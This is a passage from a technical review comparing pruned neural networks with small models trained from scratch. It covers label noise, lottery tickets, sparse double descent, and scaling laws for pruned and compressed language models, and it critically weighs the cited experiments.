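| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 1.5% | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05% | 0.3 |

The pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on five networks and the datasets differ in their number of classes. But it is what one would expect if removing weights helps by undoing memorisation. ResNet-50 had not memorised the wrong labels at all, since it gave them less probability than random guessing among a thousand classes would. Pruning made it fit those labels slightly better, as extra training would, and retraining alone did as well as pruning for this network.

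Jin and colleagues also tested whether ignoring wrong labels improves generalisation, the last step of this explanation. They deleted the training examples that the pruned network got wrong, most of which had wrong labels, and trained a full-size network on the rest for the same number of steps. With 15% noise, VGG-16's test error fell to 8.8%, compared with 12.4% for the pruned network. A network can therefore get the benefit while keeping all its weights, and deleting bad examples works better than removing weights if someone can identify those examples.

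So the main effect that pruned networks and small models share is resistance to wrong labels, which plausibly comes from having fewer weights. Most of pruning's gain on clean data seems to come from the longer training, which an ordinary small model does not get.

### Which training examples are affected

An average loss could hide large differences between examples, so Jin and colleagues sorted the training examples by influence. They used a score that Paul and colleagues had proposed, called EL2N, which measures how wrong a network still is about an example early in training. For an image $x$ with label $y$, it is

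$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert p_n(x) - y\rVert_2,$$

where $p_n(x)$ is the list of class probabilities from the $n$-th of $N$ partly trained networks, and $y$ is written as a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For MNIST and CIFAR they averaged over ten networks, each a tenth of the way through training.

Suppose there are three classes and an image is labelled as the first. A prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) is about 0.12 away from the label, while a prediction of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is about 1.21 away. An example with a high score can cause large changes to the weights, which affect the predictions for other examples. Some high-scoring images are unusual but useful, like a strangely written 7, and others have wrong labels.

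On clean data, pruning to the best sparsity lowered the training loss or left it unchanged in every group of examples. The average change for the fifth of examples with the highest scores was between 3.5 and 71 times as large as for the rest. Extra dense training also lowered the loss in almost all groups. Narrowing the network raised the loss, and no width improved it. Pruning therefore resembled extra training at low sparsity and narrowing at high sparsity. These changes in loss are better evidence of the resemblance than the matching test errors alone.

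When the labels were noisy, pruning and narrowing both raised the loss mainly on high-scoring examples. To compare the two methods fairly, Jin and colleagues pruned in a single step, retrained once, and gave the narrow networks the same amount of training. The two methods still appeared to affect groups of examples similarly.

For each method, they also listed the 10% of training examples whose loss changed most, then measured the overlap between the lists with the Jaccard index. With noise, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.74, all above the 0.05 expected by chance.

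But an overlap above chance is weak evidence that the two methods affect the same individual examples, because both tend to ignore wrong labels. Suppose 15% of labels are wrong, and each method's most-affected tenth of images is drawn at random from the wrongly labelled ones. The two lists would then have a Jaccard index of 0.5 without any agreement about which wrong labels to ignore. At 15% noise, the index was 0.57 for VGG-16, 0.37 for ResNet-20 and 0.23 for ResNet-32. At 60% noise, the same calculation gives about 0.09, and the three networks scored 0.12, 0.42 and 0.28, which suggests some agreement beyond the shared tendency to ignore wrong labels. The similarity between the methods is therefore well supported for groups of examples but weaker for individual ones. These are also training examples, so the overlap doesn't directly measure mistakes on new images, or show how the two methods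 treat rare images with correct labels, which can look much like noise.

### Equal size, different starting values

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket experiments controlled for network size. They compared winning tickets with reinitialised copies, which start from new random values. Each ticket and its copy had the same number of weights in the same positions and trained for the same time on the same data.

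The MNIST network had 266,000 weights. Tickets did best with about 13.5% of the weights left, when their test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the original network's. With 21% left, a ticket was half a percentage point more accurate than its reinitialised copies and reached its lowest validation loss about 2.5 times as fast. Both kinds of network fitted every training example with as few as 5% of the weights left, so the difference in accuracy was in generalisation. The number of weights cannot explain this difference, because a ticket and its reinitialised copies have the same number.

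Longer training cannot fully explain it either, because a winning ticket trains for no longer than the original network did. Earlier rounds of training affect the ticket only by determining which connections remain. The same is true in Jin's LeNet exception, where weight rewinding beat every amount of extra dense training. This suggests that the positions of the remaining connections carry useful information from the repeated training.

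On CIFAR-10, three small convolutional networks (which scan an image with small reusable filters) gained more, with maximum gains of 3.3 to 3.5 points. Reinitialised copies of two of them also improved a little at moderate sparsity, so the pattern of connections may help by itself. Pruning still helped when the networks were trained with dropout, which guards against overfitting by switching off random neurons during training. It added up to 2.3, 4.6 and 4.7 points beyond dropout alone. This is some evidence against Jin's conjecture that pruning helped LeNet because its training had no such guard, though the networks and images are different.

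With larger networks, the result depended on the learning rate. At the usual rate of 0.1, pruning found no winning tickets in VGG-19 or ResNet-18. At 0.01 it did find them in ResNet-18, but the best reached 89.5% accuracy, while the full network trained at 0.1 reached 90.5%. Part of the tickets' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with a poorly trained full network. When the learning rate was raised gradually at the start of training, pruning found winning tickets in VGG-19 at 0.1. For ResNet-18, this worked at 0.03 but never at 0.1.

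### Moving tickets between datasets

A ticket might owe its success to the particular images used to find it. Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) tested this in *One ticket to win them all* by finding tickets on one dataset and training them on another. They used VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with six image datasets, and replaced only the final layer, since the number of classes differed.

Tickets from ImageNet and Places365, a large collection of photographs of scenes, did nearly as well on the other datasets as tickets found on those datasets. Tickets from small datasets transferred less well. CIFAR-100 tickets transferred better than CIFAR-10 tickets, although both datasets have 50,000 training images, so the number of classes mattered as well as the number of images.

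Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, is very easy for VGG-19. With few weights removed, tickets found on Fashion-MNIST overfitted badly and had very low test accuracy, which improved with further pruning. Tickets from other datasets reached high accuracy at the same sparsity, so the number of weights alone does not explain the low accuracy, even though the improvement with pruning fits the size-reduction hypothesis.

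So a good ticket contains something useful for natural images in general. The experiment doesn't show whether this lies in the weights' values or their positions, because Morcos and colleagues compared winning tickets with random ones that had both new values and shuffled positions. Frankle and Carbin kept the positions in their random tickets, so a gap between a winning ticket and a random one can mean different things in the two papers.

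### Training the pruned architecture from scratch

If a pruned network's shape is all that matters, someone could build that shape directly and never train the large parent. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this by training pruned architectures from random starting values. One version trained for as many epochs as the parent. Since a small network needs less computation per epoch, a second version trained for longer, up to the parent's total computation (or twice the parent's epochs, for the more heavily pruned ImageNet networks).

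For structured pruning, the networks trained from scratch performed as well as the pruned ones or better. After one method removed half the channels of VGG-11, the fine-tuned network reached 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The same architecture trained from scratch reached 70.0% when trained for as many epochs as the parent, and 71.2% with the longer schedule, slightly above the parent's 70.8%. The inherited weights seemed to give no benefit, and training length again accounted for part of the difference.

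For unstructured pruning, the result depended on sparsity and dataset. On CIFAR, training from scratch for the longer budget roughly matched fine-tuning up to 80% sparsity, but at 95% fine-tuning often gave higher accuracy. On ImageNet, fine-tuning gave higher accuracy at lower sparsity too. With 60% of its convolutional weights removed, ResNet-50 reached 76.1% accuracy after fine-tuning and 74.9% when trained from scratch.

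These results seem to contradict the lottery ticket experiments, in which random starting values did much worse. Liu and colleagues traced the conflict on CIFAR-10 to the learning rate. For a ResNet-50 pruned in one step to 80% sparsity, they found these accuracies:

| Initial learning rate | Original starting values | New random values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

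At the higher learning rate, the original values have no real advantage, and both networks are more accurate. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this for VGG-19 up to 80% sparsity. When they increased the learning rate gradually, they also found winning tickets at 98.5% sparsity, where reinitialised copies did much worse. Their explanation is that a network with plenty of spare weights can train from almost any starting values, but a very sparse one cannot. If so, the two groups were mostly studying different ranges of sparsity.

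Later work also questioned the result for structured pruning. Liu's group had usually fine-tuned at the lowest learning rate of the original schedule, for 20 epochs on ImageNet. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that pruned networks fine-tuned for 90 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 or 0.01 and then decayed, outperformed the same architectures trained from scratch. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods, which adjust the weights and the choice of connections together, also outperformed retraining from random weights.

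Pruned networks and small models each do better when the training conditions favour them, so I don't think any of these papers shows that inherited weights are always useless or always valuable. At moderate sizes on small datasets, a pruned network and a small model of the same shape can reach similar accuracy if both are trained well. Similar accuracy is harder to reach when pruning removes individual weights at high sparsity or on a large dataset.

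### Sparse double descent

Under label noise, heavy pruning can help and moderate pruning can do harm. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, iteratively pruned classifiers that they had trained with 20, 40 or 80% wrong labels, and measured test accuracy after every round. They divide the curve into four phases:

1. At low sparsity, the network still memorises everything and performs about as well as its parent.
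2. Near the point where it can only just fit all the labels, test accuracy falls.
3. At high sparsity, generally above 90%, the network can no longer fit the wrong labels and test accuracy rises, often far above the parent's.
4. At extreme sparsity, it loses useful information as well, and both training and test accuracy collapse.

This is the second peak along the sparsity axis that double descent theory suggested. It does not conflict with the gains Jin reported, which come from the best sparsity for each network. A developer who stopped pruning at a moderate sparsity could see the opposite effect.

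He and colleagues saw the curve with magnitude-based, gradient-based and even random pruning, and with several retraining methods. This is further evidence that the number of weights has a real effect when labels are wrong. More label noise moved the harmful phase to lower sparsity, as expected if a network needs more weights to memorise more wrong labels.

How much a network can memorise depends on its starting values as well as its number of weights. Reinitialised networks went through the same phases as winning tickets, but at lower sparsity. At some sparsities, a reinitialised network had therefore stopped memorising the wrong labels while the ticket was still fitting them. The reinitialised network was then much more accurate, the opposite of the result on clean data. A plausible explanation is that good starting values let a sparse network fit more of its training data, which would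 improve accuracy on clean data but reduce it when labels are wrong.

Without added noise, the curve barely appeared. He and colleagues suggest that the dip may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, that it may occur over a range of sparsity too narrow for most experiments to sample, or that other benefits of pruning may hide it. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023) notes that ordinary double descent sometimes appears on CIFAR-100 without added noise, and that images which fit several categories can act as natural label noise. The dip was also slight when He and colleagues simulated early stopping by recording each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy. Accuracy then generally rose with pruning until the network was quite sparse.

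### Pruning as a disturbance

Another explanation for pruning's benefits is that removing parts of a network disrupts it during training. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, argue that pruning works like adding random noise to the network's internal signals (not to its training labels). A network that keeps losing parts has to find a solution that still works after small changes. Such solutions are called flat, because the error hardly rises when the weights change slightly, and they often generalise well.

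To measure the shock, they compared test accuracy immediately before and after each pruning step:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{t_{\text{before}} - t_{\text{after}}}{t_{\text{before}}}.$$

Instability is the fraction of accuracy lost to pruning, so a drop from 80% to 60% is an instability of 0.25. The experiments pruned whole filters from VGG-11 and ResNet-18 at intervals during training on CIFAR-10. They varied which filters were removed and how many at a time, but the total was always 42% of the weights for VGG-11 and 46% for ResNet-18.

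With the number of weights fixed, less stable pruning procedures produced networks with higher test accuracy. Over ten runs of each configuration, the correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG-11 and −0.43 for ResNet-18. Removing the largest filters did more damage at first than removing the smallest, but gave better networks in the end. However, once pruning was already very disruptive, making it more so did harm, and when ResNet-18 lost 59% of its weights, removing the largest filters no longer beat removing the smallest.

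Bartoldson and colleagues then set the weights to zero temporarily and restored them after the network had adapted. The network still had the full benefit of permanent pruning. They also found that less stable pruning led to flatter solutions. These results suggest that the gain does not depend on ending up with a smaller network.

He et al. got a different result when they took sparse networks trained with noisy labels, restored the pruned weights at zero and continued training at a low learning rate. The networks moved away from their sparse solutions and overfitted badly, and the new solutions were sharper than those of the original dense network. He et al. take this as evidence against the flatness explanation.

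Bartoldson's group used clean labels and removed less than half of the weights in their main tests. He's group used noisy labels, and the networks that gained most from pruning had usually lost more than 90% of their weights. If the gains on clean data come from what happens during training, they can persist after the weights are restored, but gains that come from being unable to memorise wrong labels should disappear once the network can memorise them again. Jin's controls showed the same division. The evidence on flatness is less decisive because He's group measured the solutions reached after restoring the weights, not the sparse ones.

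On clean data, the two candidate explanations are the longer training and the shocks. Jin's first control shows that shocks from removing weights are unnecessary, because a dense network that never lost any weights did just as well. Bartoldson's gains came from pruning within a single training run, which suggests that repeated full retraining is unnecessary too. The two explanations may overlap, though neither paper tests this. Returning the learning rate to a high value also disturbs a trained network, so Jin's control may include a shock too.

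Jin's results also include a case that does not fit Bartoldson's account. Random pruning ought to be more disruptive than magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, so on that account it should generalise better. On clean data, random pruning at its best sparsity never did better than magnitude pruning, and it was about half a point worse for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With wrong labels, however, it beat magnitude pruning on 9 of the 13 combinations.

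He et al. propose their own explanation, based on how far the weights move during training. Networks whose weights stay close to their starting values tend to memorise less. On MNIST, this distance and the test error rose and fell together as sparsity changed. The match was poorer on CIFAR, where networks in the harmful phase generalised worse than the dense parent even though their weights had moved no further.

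### How far the experiments reach

Most of the evidence comes from small images and from three to five runs of each experiment. ImageNet was the dataset on which wrong labels mattered least, and Jin et al. tested it at only two noise levels, 0 and 15%. Their wrong labels were also uniformly random, whereas real mistakes tend to confuse similar things, such as cats and dogs. He et al. tried that kind of noise and saw the same four phases, but they did not separate the effects of retraining from those of removal.

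The papers have often reached conflicting results because they used different learning rates or training lengths. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still describes the lack of an agreed experimental setting as an obstacle to research on lottery tickets.

All the main comparisons use classification, where each image has one label and a prediction is either right or wrong. Facebook AI (2019) reports winning tickets in other settings. Transformers with more than 200 million weights came close to full performance on machine translation with a third of their weights, and tickets beat random subnetworks on many Atari games, though not all. These results show that starting values and connections matter outside image classification, but they do not separate the effect of fewer weights from the effect of longer training. That question is different for language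 models, because much of their training text has no single correct continuation. Researchers have since compared pruned language models with models of the same size trained from scratch.

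## Matched-size experiments on language models

Researchers usually track a language model's training by its loss on unseen text. This is the same loss as for image classifiers, with the next token in place of the label, averaged over many tokens. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of this average loss. A model with a perplexity of 9 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text, so researchers can fit formulas to it, called scaling laws, which include a term for model size. If pruning removes weights during training, it is not obvious which size to use in the formula.

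### Average size during training

The standard formula is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $L$ is the final loss, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments.

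Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, changed one term to cover models that lose weights while they train. (Tian Jin was also the first author of the 2022 experiments on image classifiers.) They replaced $N$ with $\bar N$, the average number of weights over the whole of training:

$$L=\frac{A}{\bar N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Suppose a network has 100 million weights for the first quarter of its training steps, falls steadily to 20 million over the middle half, and stays at 20 million for the last quarter. Its average size in millions is

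$$\tfrac14\times 100+\tfrac12\times 60+\tfrac14\times 20=60.$$

The law predicts that this network, which finishes with 20 million weights, will end with the same loss as a dense model with 60 million weights trained on the same number of tokens. An ordinary model with 20 million weights should do worse, so the network's final size is the wrong number to put in the formula.

To test this, the group started from a network with 138 million removable weights and pruned it during training to 20, 40, 60 or 80% sparsity. Every 100 steps, they removed a fixed fraction of the remaining weights, smallest first. They compared each sparse network with a dense one of the same average size, which they set by adjusting the dense network's width. Because width changes only in fixed steps, they trained two dense models near each target size and interpolated between them. The final losses within each of the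 four pairs were similar.

They repeated the comparison with a network that started with 1.14 billion weights and had half of them pruned during training on 144 billion tokens. It scored 2.44, and the dense model it was compared with scored 2.46. The paper calls these numbers perplexities, but they look like losses. The dense model had 1.34 times as many weights as the pruned network had at the end of training.

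Jin and colleagues then fitted the law to 30 models, from networks of 58, 162 and 468 million weights at five sparsity levels and two training lengths. The predicted loss was off by 0.016 on average, with an error of 0.007 for dense models and 0.03 at 60% sparsity, so the law describes pruned models less well than the dense ones it was derived from. They also use it to recommend a model that averages 28 billion weights during training and ends with 14 billion. The average is about 60 times the size of the largest network in the fit, so the recommendation is a long extrapolation.

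The timing of pruning also matters. The group tried ten combinations of start time and duration, each at four sparsity levels and two training lengths, for a total of 80 schedules. Starting pruning after 25% of the training computation and stopping at 75% gave the lowest loss or came within 0.01 of it. Starting much later left the model too little time to recover, especially at high sparsity.

This timetable divides up computation, whereas the toy schedule divides up steps. A step with 20 million weights takes a fifth as much computation as one with 100 million, so the last quarter of the computation covers far more than a quarter of the steps. A network that ends at 80% sparsity therefore averages about 40% of its starting size, which is less than the 60% in the toy schedule but still twice its final size.

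### Why the average might be the right number

Jin and colleagues also offer a derivation. Suppose the loss falls as a power of the computation $C$ spent so far, $L=(K/C)^{\alpha}$. A little extra computation $\Delta C$ then lowers the loss by about

$$\alpha K^{\alpha}\,C^{-\alpha-1}\,\Delta C.$$

The computation in each step is proportional to the number of weights at that step. If the factor $C^{-\alpha-1}$ stayed constant, the total fall in loss would be proportional to the number of weights summed over all steps, and so to the average number of weights. The group reports that the factor becomes essentially constant after about 100 rounds of pruning.

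This step is weak. The estimate of $\alpha$ for most of training is 0.203. Between the quarter mark and the end, $C$ grows fourfold, which divides the factor by about 5. By this argument, a weight that is present early should lower the loss more than one that is present late, and a plain average would be wrong. The support for the law is its fit to the 30 models.

The effect of average size is also hard to separate from the effect of computation. Training computation is usually estimated as $6\bar N D$, where $\bar N$ is the average size and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so two models with the same average size and number of tokens have also used the same computation. The sparse networks may match larger dense ones because they had more weights during training, or simply because they were trained with more computation.

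Either way, the law does not support the size-reduction hypothesis. Removing weights always lowers $\bar N$, so the law predicts that a pruned network will do slightly worse than its unpruned parent would have on the same tokens. One likely reason the gains seen in image classifiers are absent is that these models had little chance to memorise anything. The text collection holds 197.7 billion tokens and the longest run used 188.8 billion, so no run needed to repeat any text, whereas an image classifier may go through its training set 182 times.

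### Pruning against training from scratch

Developers more often prune a model after its main training. Xu and colleagues, whose half-size language models were described earlier, tested whether this works better than training a small model from scratch. They trained their own parent model, which had 8 billion weights and the Llama-3.1-8B design, on 200 billion tokens, then pruned it in several ways and retrained each pruned model on another 50 billion.

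For each pruned model, the researchers trained two controls with the same architecture but random starting values. They trained one on the same 50 billion tokens used to retrain the pruned model, and the other on all 250 billion tokens used to train the parent and retrain the pruned model. They chose the learning rate separately for every run, which removes a difference that had confounded the older work on image classifiers.

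The average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, in per cent, was as follows:

| Pruning method, half the weights removed | Pruned | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth (whole layers) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Minitron width (channels) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| FLAP (channels and attention heads) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
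| Sheared LLaMA (learned choice of parts) | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, two of every four weights | 66.7 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT, two of every four weights | 66.7 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |

Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of the signal it receives, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT uses a score similar to Optimal Brain Surgeon's and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Minitron depth pruning removes the block of consecutive layers whose absence raises the loss least.

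With 50 billion tokens each, the pruned model scored higher in every comparison, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. Models of the same size and shape can therefore perform quite differently because of their initial weights.

When the small model is trained on 250 billion tokens, the gaps shrink to between 0.4 and 1.8 points and no longer all favour pruning. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch catches up with structured pruning, while removing individual weights keeps an advantage. The table supports this only in part, because FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, both structured methods, still lead. SparseGPT, which removes individual weights, falls slightly behind when it keeps two of every four weights.

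Several of these gaps are also too small to trust. The paper's error estimates for the individual tests imply an uncertainty of about 0.6 points in the difference between two averages, and the group trained each model only once. The 1.8-point loss for depth pruning is probably real, but the 0.9-point lead for unstructured Wanda may be due to chance.

Comparisons between methods are even less reliable. The paper reports two scores for the same width-pruned model on the OpenBookQA science test, 40.4% in one place and 29.8% in another, probably because the scoring changed. FLAP's results are closer to the lower score and Wanda's are closer to the higher one, so the two methods' averages may not be comparable.

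### What the surviving weights carry

Xu and colleagues think that a pruned model inherits knowledge in its parent's individual weights, and that extra training on more text does not fully replace this knowledge. The first claim has good support. They also pruned Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same design as their own parent model but had far more training. After width pruning and the same 50 billion tokens of retraining, the model pruned from Meta's parent averaged 70.1% and the one pruned from their own parent averaged 65.7%. The two pruned models have the same shape and size, so the difference must come from their parents.

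A pruned model's weights can be a much better starting point for training than random ones, even when pruning has badly damaged the model's performance. Immediately after width pruning, the model derived from the researchers' own parent had a perplexity of about 36,800 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and did little better than guessing on most of the tests. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, its perplexity was 9.0, while the model trained from scratch on the same tokens reached only 11.2.

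The claim that more text cannot replace this inheritance is weaker. For Wanda and SparseGPT, the control trained from scratch is a sparse network with zeros fixed in the same positions as in the pruned model. Such networks are hard to train from random values, as the lottery ticket experiments showed and Xu and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who wanted a small model would build a dense one. The best dense model of this size that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch with 250 billion tokens averaged 67.5%, only 0.6 points below the best pruned model in the table.

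The advantage of pruning also fades with longer training. For depth pruning it was 10.9 points when both models trained for 10 billion tokens after their different starts, 3.7 at 50 billion and 0.8 at 500 billion. Heavier pruning had different effects on the two Minitron methods (points of average accuracy over the small model, with 50 billion tokens each):

| Share of the parent removed | Depth pruning | Width pruning |
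|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.7 | +6.4 |
| 62.5% | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| 75% | +0.7 | +5.0 |
| 81.3% | −0.2 | +5.1 |

The advantage vanishes near 81% only with depth pruning, though Xu and colleagues state this without the qualification. At that point the depth-pruned model has 2 of its original 32 layers and presumably little of the parent's computation. It and the small model have the same loss on held-out text, their averages are 48.1% and 48.3%, and they differ by more than 2 points on only one of the eight tests. The width-pruned model has all 32 layers, each much narrower, and keeps a clear lead at the same total size. Pruned and small models can therefore converge, but having few weights is not enough to make them do so.

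These results also limit the average-parameter law. Training an 8-billion-weight parent and then pruning it gives an average size of about 7.3 billion weights over 250 billion tokens, and uses about 1.6 times the computation of training the 4.5-billion-weight model directly. If average size determined the outcome, all eight pruned models should have comfortably beaten the small one, but three did not. The law came from removing individual weights gradually, starting early in training, whereas Xu and colleagues removed half the model in one step, four fifths of the way through. Pruning late and suddenly probably loses part of what the larger model learned.

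The unstructured Wanda model had half as many weights as its parent but a lower WikiText-2 perplexity (8.4 against 9.0). This does not establish the old claim that pruning improves a network, because the pruned model had also trained for another 50 billion tokens, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that training from the effect of removing weights. In image classifiers, the extra training accounted for most of the gain.

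These results come from one model design and one source of text. Developers of released models often retrain with distillation, which might favour pruning, but the group did not.

### Fact recall and learning from the prompt

Averages over many tests may hide a change in which abilities a model has. An earlier study, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023), looked for such a change in models that are now several generations old. It compared the models' ability to recall facts from training with their ability to pick up information or a rule from the prompt (in-context learning).

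The main tests used four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights. The group pruned them with SparseGPT, without retraining. For each task, they looked for the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the dense models' accuracy. The 5% is relative, so a score of 60% could fall to 57%.

| Task | Highest sparsity within the limit |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no supporting text | 30% |
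| Web search questions, no supporting text | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a passage holding the answer | 50% |
| Search questions, with a passage holding the answer | 60% |
| Questions where the passage contradicts the true answer | 70% |
| Learning a straight-line rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning a small neural network's rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | 70% |

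In the last three tasks, each example is a short list of whole numbers with a label, and the model has to label a new list, so background knowledge is of little use. In the task with false passages, the model has to follow the passage and ignore what it learned in training, which means it cannot answer correctly from memory.

Perplexity was a poor indicator of the loss of facts. At 30% sparsity, it had risen only from 10.9 to 11.0 for the larger OPT model and from 5.9 to 6.1 for the larger LLaMA. Abilities were lost in the same order with another pruning method, Wanda, and in another model family, Pythia, although in these tests the ability to learn a straight-line rule survived only to 50% sparsity.

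The group then compared separately trained OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same number of tokens. On questions without supporting text, going from 30 to 13 billion weights reduced accuracy by more than 5%. When the prompt included a supporting passage, accuracy stayed within that 5% limit down to 6.7 billion weights. Reducing model size therefore resembled pruning in that it impaired recall of facts before use of the prompt.

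Jin and colleagues suggest that both effects come from scale itself. A model may need weights in proportion to the number of separate facts it stores, while a small, reusable set of weights may be enough for learning from examples. If so, pruned networks and small models would share a mechanism. The experiment makes this idea plausible, but many other explanations remain possible.

The pruned models were not trained further after pruning. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights using a small sample of text, but this is very different from training. The models may have lost facts because too few weights were left to store them, or because pruning disrupted the steps that retrieve them. More training would probably repair retrieval but could not restore facts that no longer fit in the remaining weights. A small OPT model was not pruned, so if it fails to recall a fact, it probably never learned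 it.

The sizes do not match either. The next OPT model below 30 billion weights has 13 billion, a cut of 57%, so the comparison cannot show whether small models also start to lose facts at a cut of around 30%. The 6.7-billion-weight model corresponds to a cut of 78%. Pruning the 30-billion-weight model that far in one step would ruin it, since at 80% sparsity its perplexity was 35.4, more than three times its original value. The 6.7-billion-weight model, however, still answered questions from a passage almost as well as the largest model. At this size, a pruned model and a small model would therefore have behaved very differently, even though both lose their abilities in the same order.

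The scoring may also explain part of that order. A model that only guesses gets almost no trivia questions right but half of all two-way classifications. If accuracy on a two-way task falls from 80% to 76%, the relative fall is 5%, but the model has lost 4 of the 30 points by which it beat guessing, or 13%. The same limit therefore makes learning from examples look more resistant to pruning than recalling facts. Jin and colleagues checked whether their classification tasks were too easy, and performance on a harder version with eight numbers per example held up to 80% sparsity. Guessing doesn't inflate scores on questions that come with a passage, and performance on these also held up to higher sparsity than on questions without one. The difference between recall and use of the prompt is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

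Pruning raised the scores in a few cases. The 30-billion-weight OPT model improved by 9.7% on questions that came with a false passage, without any retraining that could explain the gain. Pruning may have weakened the model's memory of the true answer, making it more likely to follow the passage. The model would then have improved by forgetting, as image classifiers can when they forget wrong labels, but this would hardly count as better generalisation if a user wanted the truth.

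The models that Xu and colleagues trained had time to recover after pruning, but their eight tests do not separate recall from use of the prompt. A proper test of the idea would compare a fully retrained pruned model with a small model of the same size on facts whose frequency in the training text is known.

### Effective parameter count

If the number of weights is a poor measure of what a compressed model can do, some other number might be better. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, give each compression format a multiplier, $\text{eff}$, and put it into the size term of the scaling law:

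$$L=\frac{a}{(N\cdot\text{eff})^{b}}+\frac{c}{D^{d}}+e.$$

The product $N\cdot\text{eff}$ is the effective parameter count, the size of the dense, uncompressed model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of text. It puts quantised and sparse models on one scale. The group found the multiplier, eff, for each format by training Llama-type models of several sizes in that format. For two settings, they checked that the same multiplier also worked with twice as much text.

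A network with 1,000 million weight positions would have these effective counts:

| Format | Non-zero weights (millions) | Effective count (millions) | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,000 | 923 | 0.01 |
| 50% sparse | 500 | 871 | 0.07 |
| 2-bit weights | 1,000 | 702 | 0.12 |
| 75% sparse | 250 | 622 | 0.28 |
| 1-bit weights | 1,000 | 466 | 0.36 |

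A network that keeps a quarter of its weights at full precision has a higher effective parameter count than one that keeps all its weights at one bit. Each non-zero weight in the 75% sparse network is equivalent to about 2.5 weights in a small dense model.

These networks are compressed throughout training, unlike a model that is pruned once it is finished. Before each step, the procedure selects the largest weights and treats the rest as zero, but it still updates all of them, so a zeroed weight can return later. Under the average-parameter law, a removed weight never returns and no longer counts. An effective count of 622 million and an average size of 622 million are therefore different quantities, although both are used to predict which dense model will have the same loss.

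A multiplier that researchers fit separately for each format summarises the results without explaining them. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, tried to predict it without training a model in that exact format. They take random numbers from a bell curve, store them in the format, and measure the average squared error $m$. The multiplier is then

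$$\rho = p\,\tanh\!\big(q\,\log_{1/4} m\big)^{r},$$

where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are constants for a whole family of formats, such as all sparse ones. The logarithm has a natural meaning. An ideal code with $R$ bits per number can store such random numbers with an error of $4^{-R}$, so $\log_{1/4} m$ is the number of bits that an ideal code would need to be as accurate as the format.

The last column of the table gives this error for random numbers with a variance of 1. For the quantised formats, the calculation uses the best evenly spaced levels. Setting the smaller half of the numbers to zero gives an error of only 0.07, because small numbers contribute little to the total. The effective count falls as the error rises down the table, even though the rows mix pruning and quantisation. This is modest evidence that the two kinds of compression harm a model in similar ways.

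Panferov and colleagues also report that multipliers can be multiplied together, except in pathological cases. If this held for the figures in the table, a network with 4-bit weights and 50% sparsity would have a multiplier of $0.923\times0.871$, or about 0.80. Their own models had only 30 to 200 million weights and were also trained in compressed form from the start.

This is probably the best argument for a shared cause based on capacity. How precisely a format can store a set of numbers predicts the loss fairly well, whereas the number of weights does not. This relationship applies to average loss during compressed training, and a model pruned or rounded after training may have a much lower effective number of weights than predicted.

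### What equal loss leaves undetermined

Loss is averaged over all kinds of tokens, so it can hide a large decline in performance on a small share of them. Suppose one token in fifty depends on recalling a rare fact, and a model's loss on these tokens rises by 1. The model now gives the right token about 37% of the probability it gave before, which is a severe decline in recall. Its overall loss rises by only 0.02, about the difference between the sparse and dense models in the largest average-parameter pair. An improvement of about 0.02 on every other token would cancel this rise.

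That largest pair also had nearly identical averages on five tests of language and reasoning, 42.42% and 42.45%. But the sparse model was 1.9 points better at predicting the last word of a passage, and the dense model was 1.6 points better on hard science questions. The science scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the 1.6-point difference means little. Models can have similar averages because they are too weak for some of the tests to reveal a difference.

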